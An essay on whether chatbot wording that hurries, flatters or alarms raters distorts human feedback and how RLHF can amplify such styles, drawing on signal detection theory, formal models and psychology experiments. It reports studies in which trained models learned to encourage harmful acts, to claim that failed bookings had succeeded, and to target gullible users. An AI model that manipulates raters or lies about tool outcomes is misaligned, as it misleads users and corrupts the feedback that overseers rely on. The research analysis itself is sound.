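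Signal detection theory can measure this. Each answer gives the rater some impression of its quality. Correct answers make a better impression on average than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap, so she has to choose a level, her criterion, above which she accepts an answer. Her sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations.

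The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with two people trying to recognise faces. One says "old" to 84% of the faces she has seen before and 16% of the new ones, and gets 84% of the test right. The other says "old" to 98% of the faces she has seen before and 50% of the new ones, and gets only 74% right. Both have a sensitivity of 2, so their memory is equally good, but the second person says "old" more readily.

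Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that raters accept and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The number $c$ measures where the criterion lies relative to a neutral point, and a negative value means that the rater leans towards accepting.

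These figures are invented for illustration:

| Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Urgent | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Alarming, and raters check the lease | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | −0.12 |

The urgent wording makes raters more lenient and also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers while accepting 90% of the correct ones, not 60%. In the last row, fear makes raters reread the lease and find the mistakes, so the change in their state improves their verdicts.

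The share of correct verdicts can hide the damage urgency does to a rater's judgment. If half the answers are correct, urgency lowers that share from 75% to 65%. But if nine in ten are correct, urgency raises it from 79% to 85%, because it makes the rater more lenient and there are few wrong answers to reject. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would score even higher, at 90%.

A looser criterion is sometimes appropriate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, cite research in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Jurors also need more evidence to convict when the penalty is severe, which seems right. How readily a rater accepts an answer should likewise depend on how harmful a mistake would be. But an urgent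 answer makes the rater lower the standard for that answer alone, while still holding the plain answer next to it to the old standard.

The calculation assumes that impressions of correct and wrong answers follow normal curves and vary equally widely. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the second assumption is often doubtful and that yes-or-no verdicts can't test it. In the example, if impressions of correct answers vary about 1.8 times as widely as impressions of wrong ones, raters with the same ability could produce both the plain and the urgent rows just by moving their criterion. Scores from 1 to 5 would help, because an experimenter can treat each step on the scale as a separate criterion and see how acceptance of correct answers changes with acceptance of wrong ones.

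The figures also measure the total effect of the wording, so some of the change could come from raters' taste for brisk prose. Working out how much came from the wording's effect on the rater's state is as hard with acceptance rates as with scores.

### Questions with no settled answer

All of this works only if someone knows which answers are correct. But whether the owner should sign the lease depends partly on how much risk she is willing to accept, and two competent advisers could read it and disagree.

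Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, point out that a judge has to be open to argument, since otherwise there is no point in hearing the parties, but shouldn't decide cases on the skill of the advocates. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, a sign that experts could disagree. AI models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and other models acted as judges. Since there was no right answer to compare against, Suttle and Lillis measured how much the decisions depended on which model had written the arguments.

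A rater could be tested similarly, by checking whether her verdict changes with the wording when the reasons stay the same. Keeping the reasons the same helps because a skilled advocate may also find better arguments, and a judge ought to respond to those. The comparison with a court is imperfect because a judge decides the case, whereas a rater scores the speech, more like a debate judge. Also, a user who gives a single answer a thumbs up has heard from only one side.

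Experimenters can partly test whether urgency distorts judgment by planting errors. They might take sound lease advice, misquote the notice period in half the copies, and give raters plain and urgent versions of both the sound and the misquoted copies. The sound copies are essential because a rater who rejected everything would otherwise seem to have perfect judgment. If urgency makes raters miss more of the misquotations without accepting more of the sound copies, it has made them worse at checking. That is a reason to trust their judgments under urgency less when the right answer is unknown, too.

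Even if raters catch just as many errors, the urgent wording may still have distorted their judgment. Experimenters can plant only errors that have a definite correction, such as wrong sums and misquoted clauses. A frightened owner might spot them all and still give the empty shop too much weight against the profits of a good year. Raters who know that some items contain planted errors may also read more suspiciously than usual.

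Where there is no independent truth, the rater's own later view is an imperfect substitute. Suppose the owner turned down the lease after reading the alarming answer, and a year later she says the fright did her good. She never opened the shop, so she doesn't know how it would have gone, and she has had a year to think of it as a narrow escape. Her fear may also have influenced what she looked into at the time. The encyclopedia's entry on emotion describes how someone in love can miss massive evidence of deceit because love directs attention elsewhere. It also gives a more hopeful example of a nervous wedding guest whose fear prompts him to ask whether giving a toast is really dangerous. If the owner's fear made her investigate in that way, her endorsement deserves more weight.

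Flattery may be harder to undo, since an owner who now believes she is good at business will also trust her own opinion of the flattering answer. Asking her again later gives the feeling time to fade, but the beliefs she formed under its influence may remain. A related problem arises in formal work on training. If a system can change what people want, "optimal" behaviour may be undefined until someone decides which of their preferences count.

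The calm verdict is not necessarily the correct one. If raters score the alarming version higher than a plain version that gives the same reasons, something other than those reasons has affected them, but either verdict could be mistaken. Noggle's listener gave too little weight to the famine until someone described it vividly, and an owner who reads "with your own savings as the guarantee" in a calmly worded text may be underrating her risk.

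## How training for approval rewards answers that change the rater's state

A chatbot can come to hurry or flatter people without planning to and without anyone intending it. The simplest way this can happen is through a procedure called best-of-N, in which the system writes N drafts of an answer, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Suppose one draft in ten opens urgently, and the reward model learned from raters who rated urgent answers slightly higher. More than one in ten of the winning drafts will then be urgent, even though the procedure selects only by score and has no information about anyone's mood.

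Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact formula for this. Let $g$ be 1 for an urgent draft and 0 for any other, and let $U$ be the share of the system's drafts that score no higher than the one in question. Choosing the best of $N$ changes the share of urgent answers by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

The covariance is positive if urgent drafts are concentrated near the top of the ranking. A larger $N$ puts relatively more weight on the highest-ranked drafts. With 16 drafts, the weight $U^{N-1}$ is nearly zero for a draft in the middle of the ranking and 0.46 for one at the 95th percentile.

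Training changes the system itself, but the result is much the same. With the usual penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal trained system multiplies each answer's probability by a weight of $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Urgent answers become more common exactly when their average weight is higher than that of the other answers.

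Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, and they don't model the rater's state. But their formulas apply to any property of an answer, whatever the reason raters favour it. If raters choose one answer because they like its brisk prose and choose another just as often because it hurries them, both answers get the same boost.

The average reward for urgent answers can be a misleading guide to how training will affect them. Suppose plain answers all score 0, while nine in ten urgent answers annoy people and score −0.3, and the tenth scores 1. Urgent answers then average −0.17. At $\lambda = 1$, training would reduce them from 10% of outputs to about 9%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it would raise them to over 99%, nearly all of them the kind that scores 1. A developer who checked only whether urgent wording scored higher on average would miss this risk.

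Training can amplify urgency only if the system already writes some urgent answers. Raters must also favour those answers on average. When the Bradley–Terry model fits their preferences exactly, the relevant average is the mean log-odds that the urgent answer wins, taken over pairs that contain one urgent and one plain answer. Its sign determines which kind of answer gets the higher average reward. If the urgent answer wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative, and the reward model will favour plain answers overall.

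Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The responses that went along with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, made a system more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

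One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. A similar penalty could be applied to alarming wording if there were a reliable way to detect it, but it would also apply to an answer that correctly warns a bakery owner about her savings.

### How a small preference grows

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk start from a preference that depends on the rater's state. A rater in state $s$ prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

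$$p_s(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y \mid s) - r(y' \mid s)\big)$$

The reward model has to fit the average of these probabilities over all the rater states in the data. If a fraction $f$ of the verdicts come from raters whose altered state shifts their preference probability by $\delta$, the average shifts by $f\delta$. In the earlier illustration, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the verdicts led to a reward gap of about 0.12.

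The ideal system rescales both answers' probabilities by the same amount, so the rescaling cancels in their ratio and the gap multiplies the odds by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this factor is 3.3, which would raise an answer style from 10% of outputs to 27%. The factor is 1.13 at $\lambda = 1$ and 11 at $\lambda = 0.05$.

Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift. Averaging cancels errors that are independent and centred on the right answer, but a shift that always goes the same way stays in the average. Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure, because they correlate raters' verdicts. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones would.

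All of this is an untested hypothesis, and it concerns states that come from the job, not from the answer on the screen.

If the answer itself hurries every rater, the full 15-point shift produces a gap of 0.62 instead of 0.12. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the larger gap multiplies the odds of the urgent style by nearly 500 and raises its share of outputs from 10% to 98%. Real training only approximates the ideal system, so the 98% is not a forecast, but it gives an idea of how much the result depends on whether the answer itself causes the rater's state.

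If the job leaves raters exhausted, they might prefer comforting answers, and training would then produce comforting answers. It would not teach the system to exhaust raters, because no answer can change how tiring the job is. But if raters give higher scores when they feel hurried, and an answer's wording can make them feel hurried, training will reward wording that hurries them more, at least until they resent it.

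### When the reward depends on the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of systems that can change the person whose approval they seek. The usual model of sequential choice, a Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the world, and one fixed reward function. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has a whole family of reward functions, $R_\theta$. The label $\theta$ stands for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything in her that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change this state along with the world. With $w$ for the state of the world and $a$ for the action, the rules of change have the form

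$$\mathcal{T}(w_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid w_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In their main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. Bob's evaluation of each action depends on his state:

| Bob's state | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
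| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

The best behaviour depends on which of Bob's states is used to score it. Under what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, each step is scored as Bob would score it in his state at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, and every later one scores 100. Over two steps, that adds up to 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it adds up to 100, compared with 30, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

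Initial reward scores every outcome by the preferences Bob has in his starting state. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovered, it would convert him again, against his wishes at the time.

Final reward uses the state Bob ends up in. In a one-step example, if the system shows him a conspiracy theory, the converted Bob scores that 100. If it does nothing, the natural Bob scores that 10. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback most similar to this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The comparison relies on idealised assumptions, including that raters return to the same starting state before each answer. Still, the bakery owner is in much the same position when she scores an urgent answer while feeling the hurry it caused.

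Some researchers have hoped to prevent manipulation by training systems to look only one step ahead. That would protect Bob under real-time reward, but it would not protect a rater who is judging the same answer that changed her state.

Carroll and colleagues call this example normatively ambiguous because no behaviour is best according to both versions of Bob. They then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudge (−100), while energised Diana is glad of it (100). Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, though the two cases are mathematically identical. The rewards alone therefore can't determine which influence is acceptable. The same problem came up with the two frightened owners, where the answer depended on the terms of the lease.

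Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, which for Bob and Diana means doing nothing.

Their definition of an incentive to influence also doesn't require intent, so it includes systems that change someone purely as a side effect. An objective creates such an incentive if every policy that is best under it changes how the person's state develops, compared with doing nothing.

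### What cancels in a comparison

Flattery needn't reverse anyone's values the way Bob's conversion does. It may simply make everything look a bit better. Carroll and colleagues have an example of this too:

| Person's state | AI influences her | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before influence | 0 | 5 |
| After influence | 20 | 25 |

In both states, she prefers by 5 points that the system do nothing. But every reward is 20 points higher in the influenced state, so a system that maximises real-time reward over two or more steps will influence her anyway.

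The same numbers can apply to a rater who scores outputs one at a time. She gives the influencing output 20, because it has already put her in the generous state, and the other output 5. If she compares them while in one state, the other output scores higher, by 25 to 20 in the generous state and by 5 to 0 outside it.

In general, let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be what she thinks of two answers apart from her state, and let $b$ be what her state adds to both. In a pairwise choice under the Bradley–Terry formula,

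$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big((q_A + b) - (q_B + b)\big) = \sigma(q_A - q_B)$$

When a rater compares two answers side by side, the rater's state raises both scores equally, so the bonus cancels. But when each answer is rated on its own, an answer that creates the state keeps the whole bonus over answers that don't.

In the earlier bakery calculation, the urgent version raised every rater's pressure to 8 and scored 5.9, while the plain version scored 4.1 with calm raters. If a rater reads both and her pressure is still at 8 when she compares them, both score 5.9 and she is equally likely to choose either. The urgent version's 86% win rate holds only if she calms down between the two.

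Reading order could also matter. If the rater forms an opinion of each answer as she reads it and doesn't calm down in between, the urgent answer still wins 86% of the time when it comes second, but only half the time when it comes first. If the order is random, it wins about 68% of the time. So asking raters to choose between two answers may remove only part of the urgent answer's advantage.

The cancellation also fails if the state makes a rater worse at telling the answers apart. Say a careful rater picks a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, and a hurried rater 60%. A wrong answer that hurries the rater then doubles its share of wins from 20% to 40%, even though hurry itself favours neither answer. In signal detection terms, a comparison cancels out a more lenient criterion but not a loss of sensitivity. Time pressure reduced accuracy in the headline experiment, so pairwise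 choices seem to protect better against a good mood than against hurry.

Comparing answers side by side can also make superficial differences count for more. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that AI judges comparing two answers often favoured a worse one that experimenters had made more assertive or wordy, while scores for single answers were less affected. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges picked winners when asked to choose between paired answers, even though the average scores they gave each set differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that emotional delivery influenced AI judges of speech under both methods, but shifted their judgments in the same direction more consistently when they compared pairs.

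These judges may have been responding directly to the wording or the voice, so the results don't contradict the cancellation. But they mean that switching to pairwise choices could reduce the indirect effect of urgent wording and increase its direct effect. The two methods can disagree even when nobody has tampered with the answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), ratings given one at a time and side by side were inconsistent for 58% of 500 pairs.

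### Training on simulated users

Thumbs up and down are single ratings that companies can collect from users for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what might happen if a developer trained a model on them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies with a thumbs up and away from those with a thumbs down, then used the updated model for the next round.

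Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. It learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. It also learned to endorse political views, however extreme.

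Another setting comes closer to influence through the rater's state. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation, which raised their ratings later in the conversation, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Its answer earned approval by changing how the user would feel when rating. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the other three settings are mainly about agreement and lying.

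A model can learn to give bad advice even when few users reward it. In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users did so, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. It learned this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

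Averaging protects people only if the system treats them all alike. A 15-point shift in 2% of verdicts moves the average by only $f\delta = 0.3$ points, but if the system can recognise the people who give those verdicts from context, it can learn what wins their approval without losing anyone else's. Systems usually know nothing about the paid raters who judge them, so from those raters they can learn only wording that works across raters in general.

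Williams and colleagues had trouble fixing the problem. They used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests but did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on those tests.

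When the experimenters had a trained model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often seemed willing to deceive people for their own benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, so it's weak evidence of intent. The training method could produce these results without intent, because it relied on random variation in the model's replies and reinforced whatever got a thumbs up. No person took part in the experiments, which is a larger gap in the evidence, because a language model's thumbs up can't show how a reply would affect someone's mood.

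### Training on real users

Meta has since trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. Meta AI users can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then released three versions of the chatbot, trained with different weights on the predicted hearts, to randomly assigned users.

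A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% compared with the version that gave them no weight, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Because assignment was random, the training must have caused most of that rise. Most visibly, the chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly". Its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

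Users give a heart to a single reply rather than choosing between two, so a cheerful mood that made every reply look better could still earn more hearts. The result could therefore reflect influence through the rater's state, but Han and colleagues didn't measure anyone's mood, and people may reward a bubbly reply because they like the style. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot began to end replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send hearts to end a conversation warmly, so a farewell might collect them because it looks like the end of a conversation, even if it doesn't change the reader's mood.

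Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor was good at forecasting how users would respond to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They suggest using it, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that would make users less happy. They warn that on its own it would mostly measure positive tone. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, it had given users' approval more weight than the doubts of expert testers.

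## Psychology experiments on flattery, urgency and alarm

Long before chatbots, psychologists used guessing games, shop leaflets and news stories to study whether a message changes a person's state and whether that state changes the person's judgment. Separate evidence for each step doesn't prove that a message changes judgment by changing the person's state, so it matters which step an experiment tested and whether it tested both in the same people.

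### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Each player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions to guess it. When it guessed wrong, the player typed a question that would have helped. The computer then gave either praise or generic feedback. The experimenters told some of the praised players that the praise reflected what they had written, and told the others that it had no basis.

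Players who knew that the praise was empty still reported a better mood than those who got generic feedback. They also thought better of the computer, the interaction and their own performance, and they responded much like the players who took the praise as sincere. The praise improved both mood and verdicts, but the better mood may not have caused the better verdicts. A player might think well of a computer that seems to recognise a good question, regardless of mood.

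The groups were also small, with about 14 people in each, so a difference between two groups has to reach roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is modest, the study can detect it only by overestimating it. It could also easily miss a real difference between sincere and empty praise.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, by Miura and Nittono, reports two new experiments and reviews earlier ones, including Johnson, Gardner and Wiles's (2004) repeat of the animal game. The table shows the effect of flattery compared with neutral or no feedback.

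| Experiment | Mood | Liking for the computer | Opinion of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass, animal game, 41 people | better | higher | higher |
| Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, animal game, long-time computer users | better | no change | higher |
| Miura and Nittono, quiz, 72 people | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Miura and Nittono, animal game, 50 people | calmer | no clear change | no clear change |

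In the quiz, the flattering computer scored 4.03 out of 7 for likeability, the same as a computer that made no comments. Some players took the praise for sarcasm or found it irritating. For the animal game, Miura and Nittono shortened the messages and told players that the feedback was random. Flattered players then felt calmer than players who got no comments, scoring 8.59 compared with 7.25 on a scale from 3 to 12. Calmness was one of 15 outcomes, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

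The flattered players liked the computer no better than the others did (4.61 against 4.58) and, if anything, rated its performance lower. A third group, which the computer mostly criticised, liked it less (3.69), so the scale could detect a change of opinion. The experiment supports the link from message to state but found no evidence of a link from state to verdict, although with 50 people it could have missed a modest one.

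Flattery also did little to make people follow the computer's suggestions. Lee (2008), whose experiment was the model for the quiz, found that flattery made players like and trust the computer more, but no more willing to change an answer when the computer suggested it. Miura and Nittono didn't find any increase in that willingness either.

Nass and his colleagues explained such results by arguing that people automatically respond to computers as they would to other people. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated one of the group's founding experiments, which tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The participants then rated that computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. In the original study, which had ten people per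 group, those who answered on the same machine gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5). Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, both groups averaged 5.7.

Heyselaar suspects that the original participants were reacting to a novelty, but adds that people today may assume the two computers share data and so be polite to both. The failed replication weakens the general reason for expecting the flattery result to hold today, though it doesn't refute the result itself. Experiments with current chatbots, such as those in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), are a better guide.

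### Compliments that people see through

A reader may recognise a compliment as a sales tactic and still think better of whoever gave it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) describes three experiments on this by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, who distinguished explicit attitudes, which people form through thought, from implicit attitudes, which are automatic reactions.

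In one experiment, people read a department store's leaflet that praised their fashion sense, then evaluated the leaflet and the store. Some had five seconds to answer each question and others had as long as they liked. The hurried group was far more positive. Chan and Sengupta suggest that everybody reacts warmly to the compliment at first, and that people with time to think then correct for the store's obvious motive.

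The five-second limit put pressure on readers from outside the leaflet, which didn't itself hurry anyone. The experiment was therefore in effect an external state test of a flattering text, and the text failed it. If Chan and Sengupta are right, hurry matters because it keeps readers from correcting for the compliment. An answer that both flattered and hurried its reader might then gain more than the sum of the two separate effects.

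In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. A rater's later opinion therefore isn't necessarily freer of a compliment's influence than her immediate one. The owner might discount "You plainly have a head for business" when she clicks a thumbs up or down, and still prefer the same chatbot next week.

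According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, implicit attitudes also predicted better than explicit ones whether people said they would buy from the store or join its club. They were harder to change, too. In the third experiment, reading about high prices and a limited range of clothes lowered readers' explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones.

These results concern attitudes to a store, and the evidence that they arise from a pleasant feeling about oneself comes from a writing exercise. Flattery seemed to have no effect on participants who wrote about a trait they valued in themselves before seeing the leaflet, and it had a stronger effect on those who wrote about a trait they wanted to change. This is more informative than putting readers in a good or bad mood, because the exercise seems to change how much the compliment does for them. The self-affirmed readers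 gave the store lower implicit evaluations than other flattered readers did, but this isn't conclusive, because people who already feel good about themselves may be harder to please with any leaflet.

A paid rater who reads the flattering bakery answer sees someone else receive the compliment. HKUST (2016) describes experiments in which people who saw someone else being praised became envious and disliked the flatterer, even when they thought the praise was sincere. As with the leaflets, the dislike appeared only in their implicit reactions. Yet in the last study, onlookers became more willing to buy an expensive item of clothing, which helped the salesperson whose flattery had made them envious.

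Du and colleagues point out that chatbots usually flatter their users in private. So if paid raters mark down a flattering answer, a developer can't infer that the people it flatters will do the same.

### False deadlines

Urgent wording can change what people choose even when the urgency is false. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports experiments in which people chose between tasks that differed in how much they paid and how soon they seemed to expire. People were more likely to pick the worse-paid task when it came with a false deadline. The effect remained when the experimenters controlled for good reasons to do urgent tasks first, such as that they are easier or bring rewards sooner and more surely. The researchers' summary of the five experiments, reprinted in *Wants* (Lewis, 2018), a digest of new research, concludes that people behave as if an urgent task "had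 its own appeal".

ATD (2018), an association for workplace trainers, quotes Zhu's explanation that people think so much about the time frame that they overlook the outcomes. That could happen to someone who feels calm. The experiments therefore show that apparent urgency affects choices, but not that it does so by making people feel hurried. They also tested how people choose a task, whereas a rater judges a text. The line "You have to settle this now" might push the owner into signing the lease this week without affecting how she scores the advice.

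A deadline can also change how much work people think a task needs. *The Mere Deadline Effect* (Zhu, 2019) found that people with a longer deadline infer that their goal is harder, even when something irrelevant determined the deadline's length. In three experiments described by Medical Xpress (2018), people with a later deadline for tasks such as planning for retirement or organising a party thought the task was harder and committed more time and money to it. In two more experiments, the effect was weaker if the task had a clear procedure, such as summarising the statistical results of a survey, or if people had done similar work before.

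By the same logic, a short deadline should make a task look simpler. An owner who reads that she must decide now might infer that the lease can't be very complicated, and so check less of it. She need not feel any pressure to do this, because she would be acting on a belief about the lease. A rater who reads lease advice every day would presumably make that inference less often. But time and money are only rough measures of care, since someone who spends an extra hour on a lease may still miss the important clause.

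The earlier experiments on money-sharing and medical searches are more direct evidence that hurry weakens checking. But they created the pressure with a time limit, so they don't show whether a written message can make people feel hurried.

### Alarming news

Imai and colleagues describe an experiment on alarm in which Brader and others (2008) gave people a short news story about immigration. They randomly varied the story's tone and whether the picture showed a Latino or a white man. Readers answered questions that measured their anxiety, then said whether immigration should increase or decrease. Those who read the negative story with the Latino picture were the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration.

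Because the assignment was random, the experiment is evidence that the message affected readers' emotional state and, by whatever route, their opinions. Brader's team also used a statistical model to estimate how much of the change in opinion came through anxiety. Imai and colleagues objected that nobody had randomised anxiety, so the anxious readers may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their views on immigration.

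Researchers can adjust for differences measured before people read the story, but not for ones that the story creates. A negative story might convince a reader that immigration is expensive, and this belief could both make her anxious and turn her against immigration. Recording the belief wouldn't solve the problem, because the story itself changed it. The alarming bakery answer has the same problem. If it convinces the owner that the new shop could stand empty, that belief may both frighten her and give her a reason to value the advice.

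The news experiment also differs from rating because people gave their opinion of immigration, not of the article. An anxious reader could oppose immigration and still think the article was poor. Likewise, alarm could change the owner's mind about the lease without improving her opinion of the answer.

Alarming texts can also affect judgments about other subjects. Västfjäll and colleagues cite a well-known experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which people's mood after reading a newspaper article influenced how they later judged unrelated risks. This is evidence that a text can change a reader's mood and that mood can change judgment, although the judgments weren't about the article. Fear and anger affect judgments of risk differently, so a text that makes people angry about a danger may not have the same influence as one that frightens them.

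### Naming the source of a feeling

Västfjäll and colleagues describe a two-stage process that would explain why a rainy-day mood stops influencing people's judgments once they know its source. People first treat whatever they feel as a reaction to what they are judging, then correct their judgment if something makes them doubt that link. In one study, asking people which specific emotion they were feeling made them think about its cause, and the emotion then did not affect how satisfied they were with their lives. In another, moods had less effect when people believed that their feelings didn't matter to the decision.

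When people become aware of the source of their mood, they correct their judgment, but the mood itself seems to stay the same. Recordings from their facial muscles didn't change. In the earlier notation, naming the source alters $f$, the step from state to verdict, but not $g$, the step from message to state. So if raters report how anxious they feel before they give a verdict, as Brader's readers did before giving their opinion, the question may weaken the influence that the experimenter wants to study.

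It is less clear whether naming the source also works when the feeling comes from the thing people are judging. Västfjäll and colleagues assume that people generally know the source of such feelings because they are already paying attention to it. They also quote another researcher who called it "very much an open question" whether these feelings follow the same principles as moods from other sources.

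The flattery experiments offer some evidence on whether a warning would help. Players of the animal game knew that the computer's praise was baseless, but in the original version they still rated the computer more highly. Readers of the store leaflet corrected for its compliments when they had time to think, but not when they were hurried, and the correction seemed to wear off within three days. If a warning about flattery works in the same way, it may improve a rater's immediate verdict but do little for her later choices. The comparison with the rainy day is loose, however, because the weather lost its influence when people realised that it had affected their mood, and a player can know that praise is empty without realising that it has put him in a good mood.

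People can also know which object caused a feeling without knowing which feature of it was responsible. In another experiment in the review, people listened to a philosophical talk delivered in either a happy or a sad voice. The two versions were close to matched, with the same content but different delivery. The voice changed the listeners' mood, and the mood changed how they responded to something humorous, but they weren't aware that the tone had affected how they felt.

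The bakery owner could similarly blame the lease for all her alarm when part of it came from the sentence about February. Telling her that the answer alarmed her wouldn't help, because she already knows that and thinks her alarm is justified. It would be more useful to warn her about the wording, perhaps by showing her the plain version next to it.

### How feelings combine

A feeling from an unrelated source can push a judgment in its own direction or in the opposite one. In the experiment with the talk, a mood that matched the response to the humour added to it, and one that clashed with it partly cancelled it out. Västfjäll and colleagues also review cases of contrast. People thought more highly of a funny film clip after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one. People who had sat in a pleasant room were happier with life in general but less satisfied with their own housing, because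 they compared it with the room. If a rater reads an alarming answer and then a calm one, the calm one might benefit from the contrast.

People can also average two pleasant feelings instead of adding them. Shoppers in one study rated an excellent bed higher on its own than when it was paired with a chest that was only fairly good. A bland compliment might similarly lower an evaluator's rating of an excellent answer.

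Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that a strong emotion often influences unrelated judgments less than a vague mood does, because people know what caused the emotion. As the emotion fades, they stop thinking about its cause but remain in a diffuse mood, which can then affect their other judgments. In a long rating session, an alarming answer might therefore distort the scores of answers that come well after it. A study that measured only the alarming answer's own score would miss this effect.

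Paolini, Harwood and colleagues (2021), in *Emotions in Intergroup Contact*, used the same materials to produce feelings caused by the thing being judged and feelings caused by something else, then compared their effects. In their first experiment, 93 white Australian students took a class with a Pakistani tutor. The experimenters made the students happy or sad, and arranged for the feeling to come either from the tutor or from something unrelated. Sad students showed less ethnic bias than happy ones when the source was unrelated, but more when the source was the tutor.

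The experimenters assigned whole classes to happiness or sadness, with only three classes per condition, so differences between the classes could explain part of the result. But a second experiment, on the attitudes of 492 white American men towards Arabs, also found that the effects of happiness and sadness depended on their source. Anger had similar effects whatever its source. Paolini and colleagues argue that this is because people already associate anger with relations between ethnic groups, so it seems relevant wherever it came from.

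This is a problem for external state tests, where the rater's bad feeling comes from an unrelated source, such as a sad film before the rating session, rather than from the alarming answer being judged. If raters are like the students, the two sources could push their verdicts in opposite directions, and the test would then give the wrong sign for the answer's influence.

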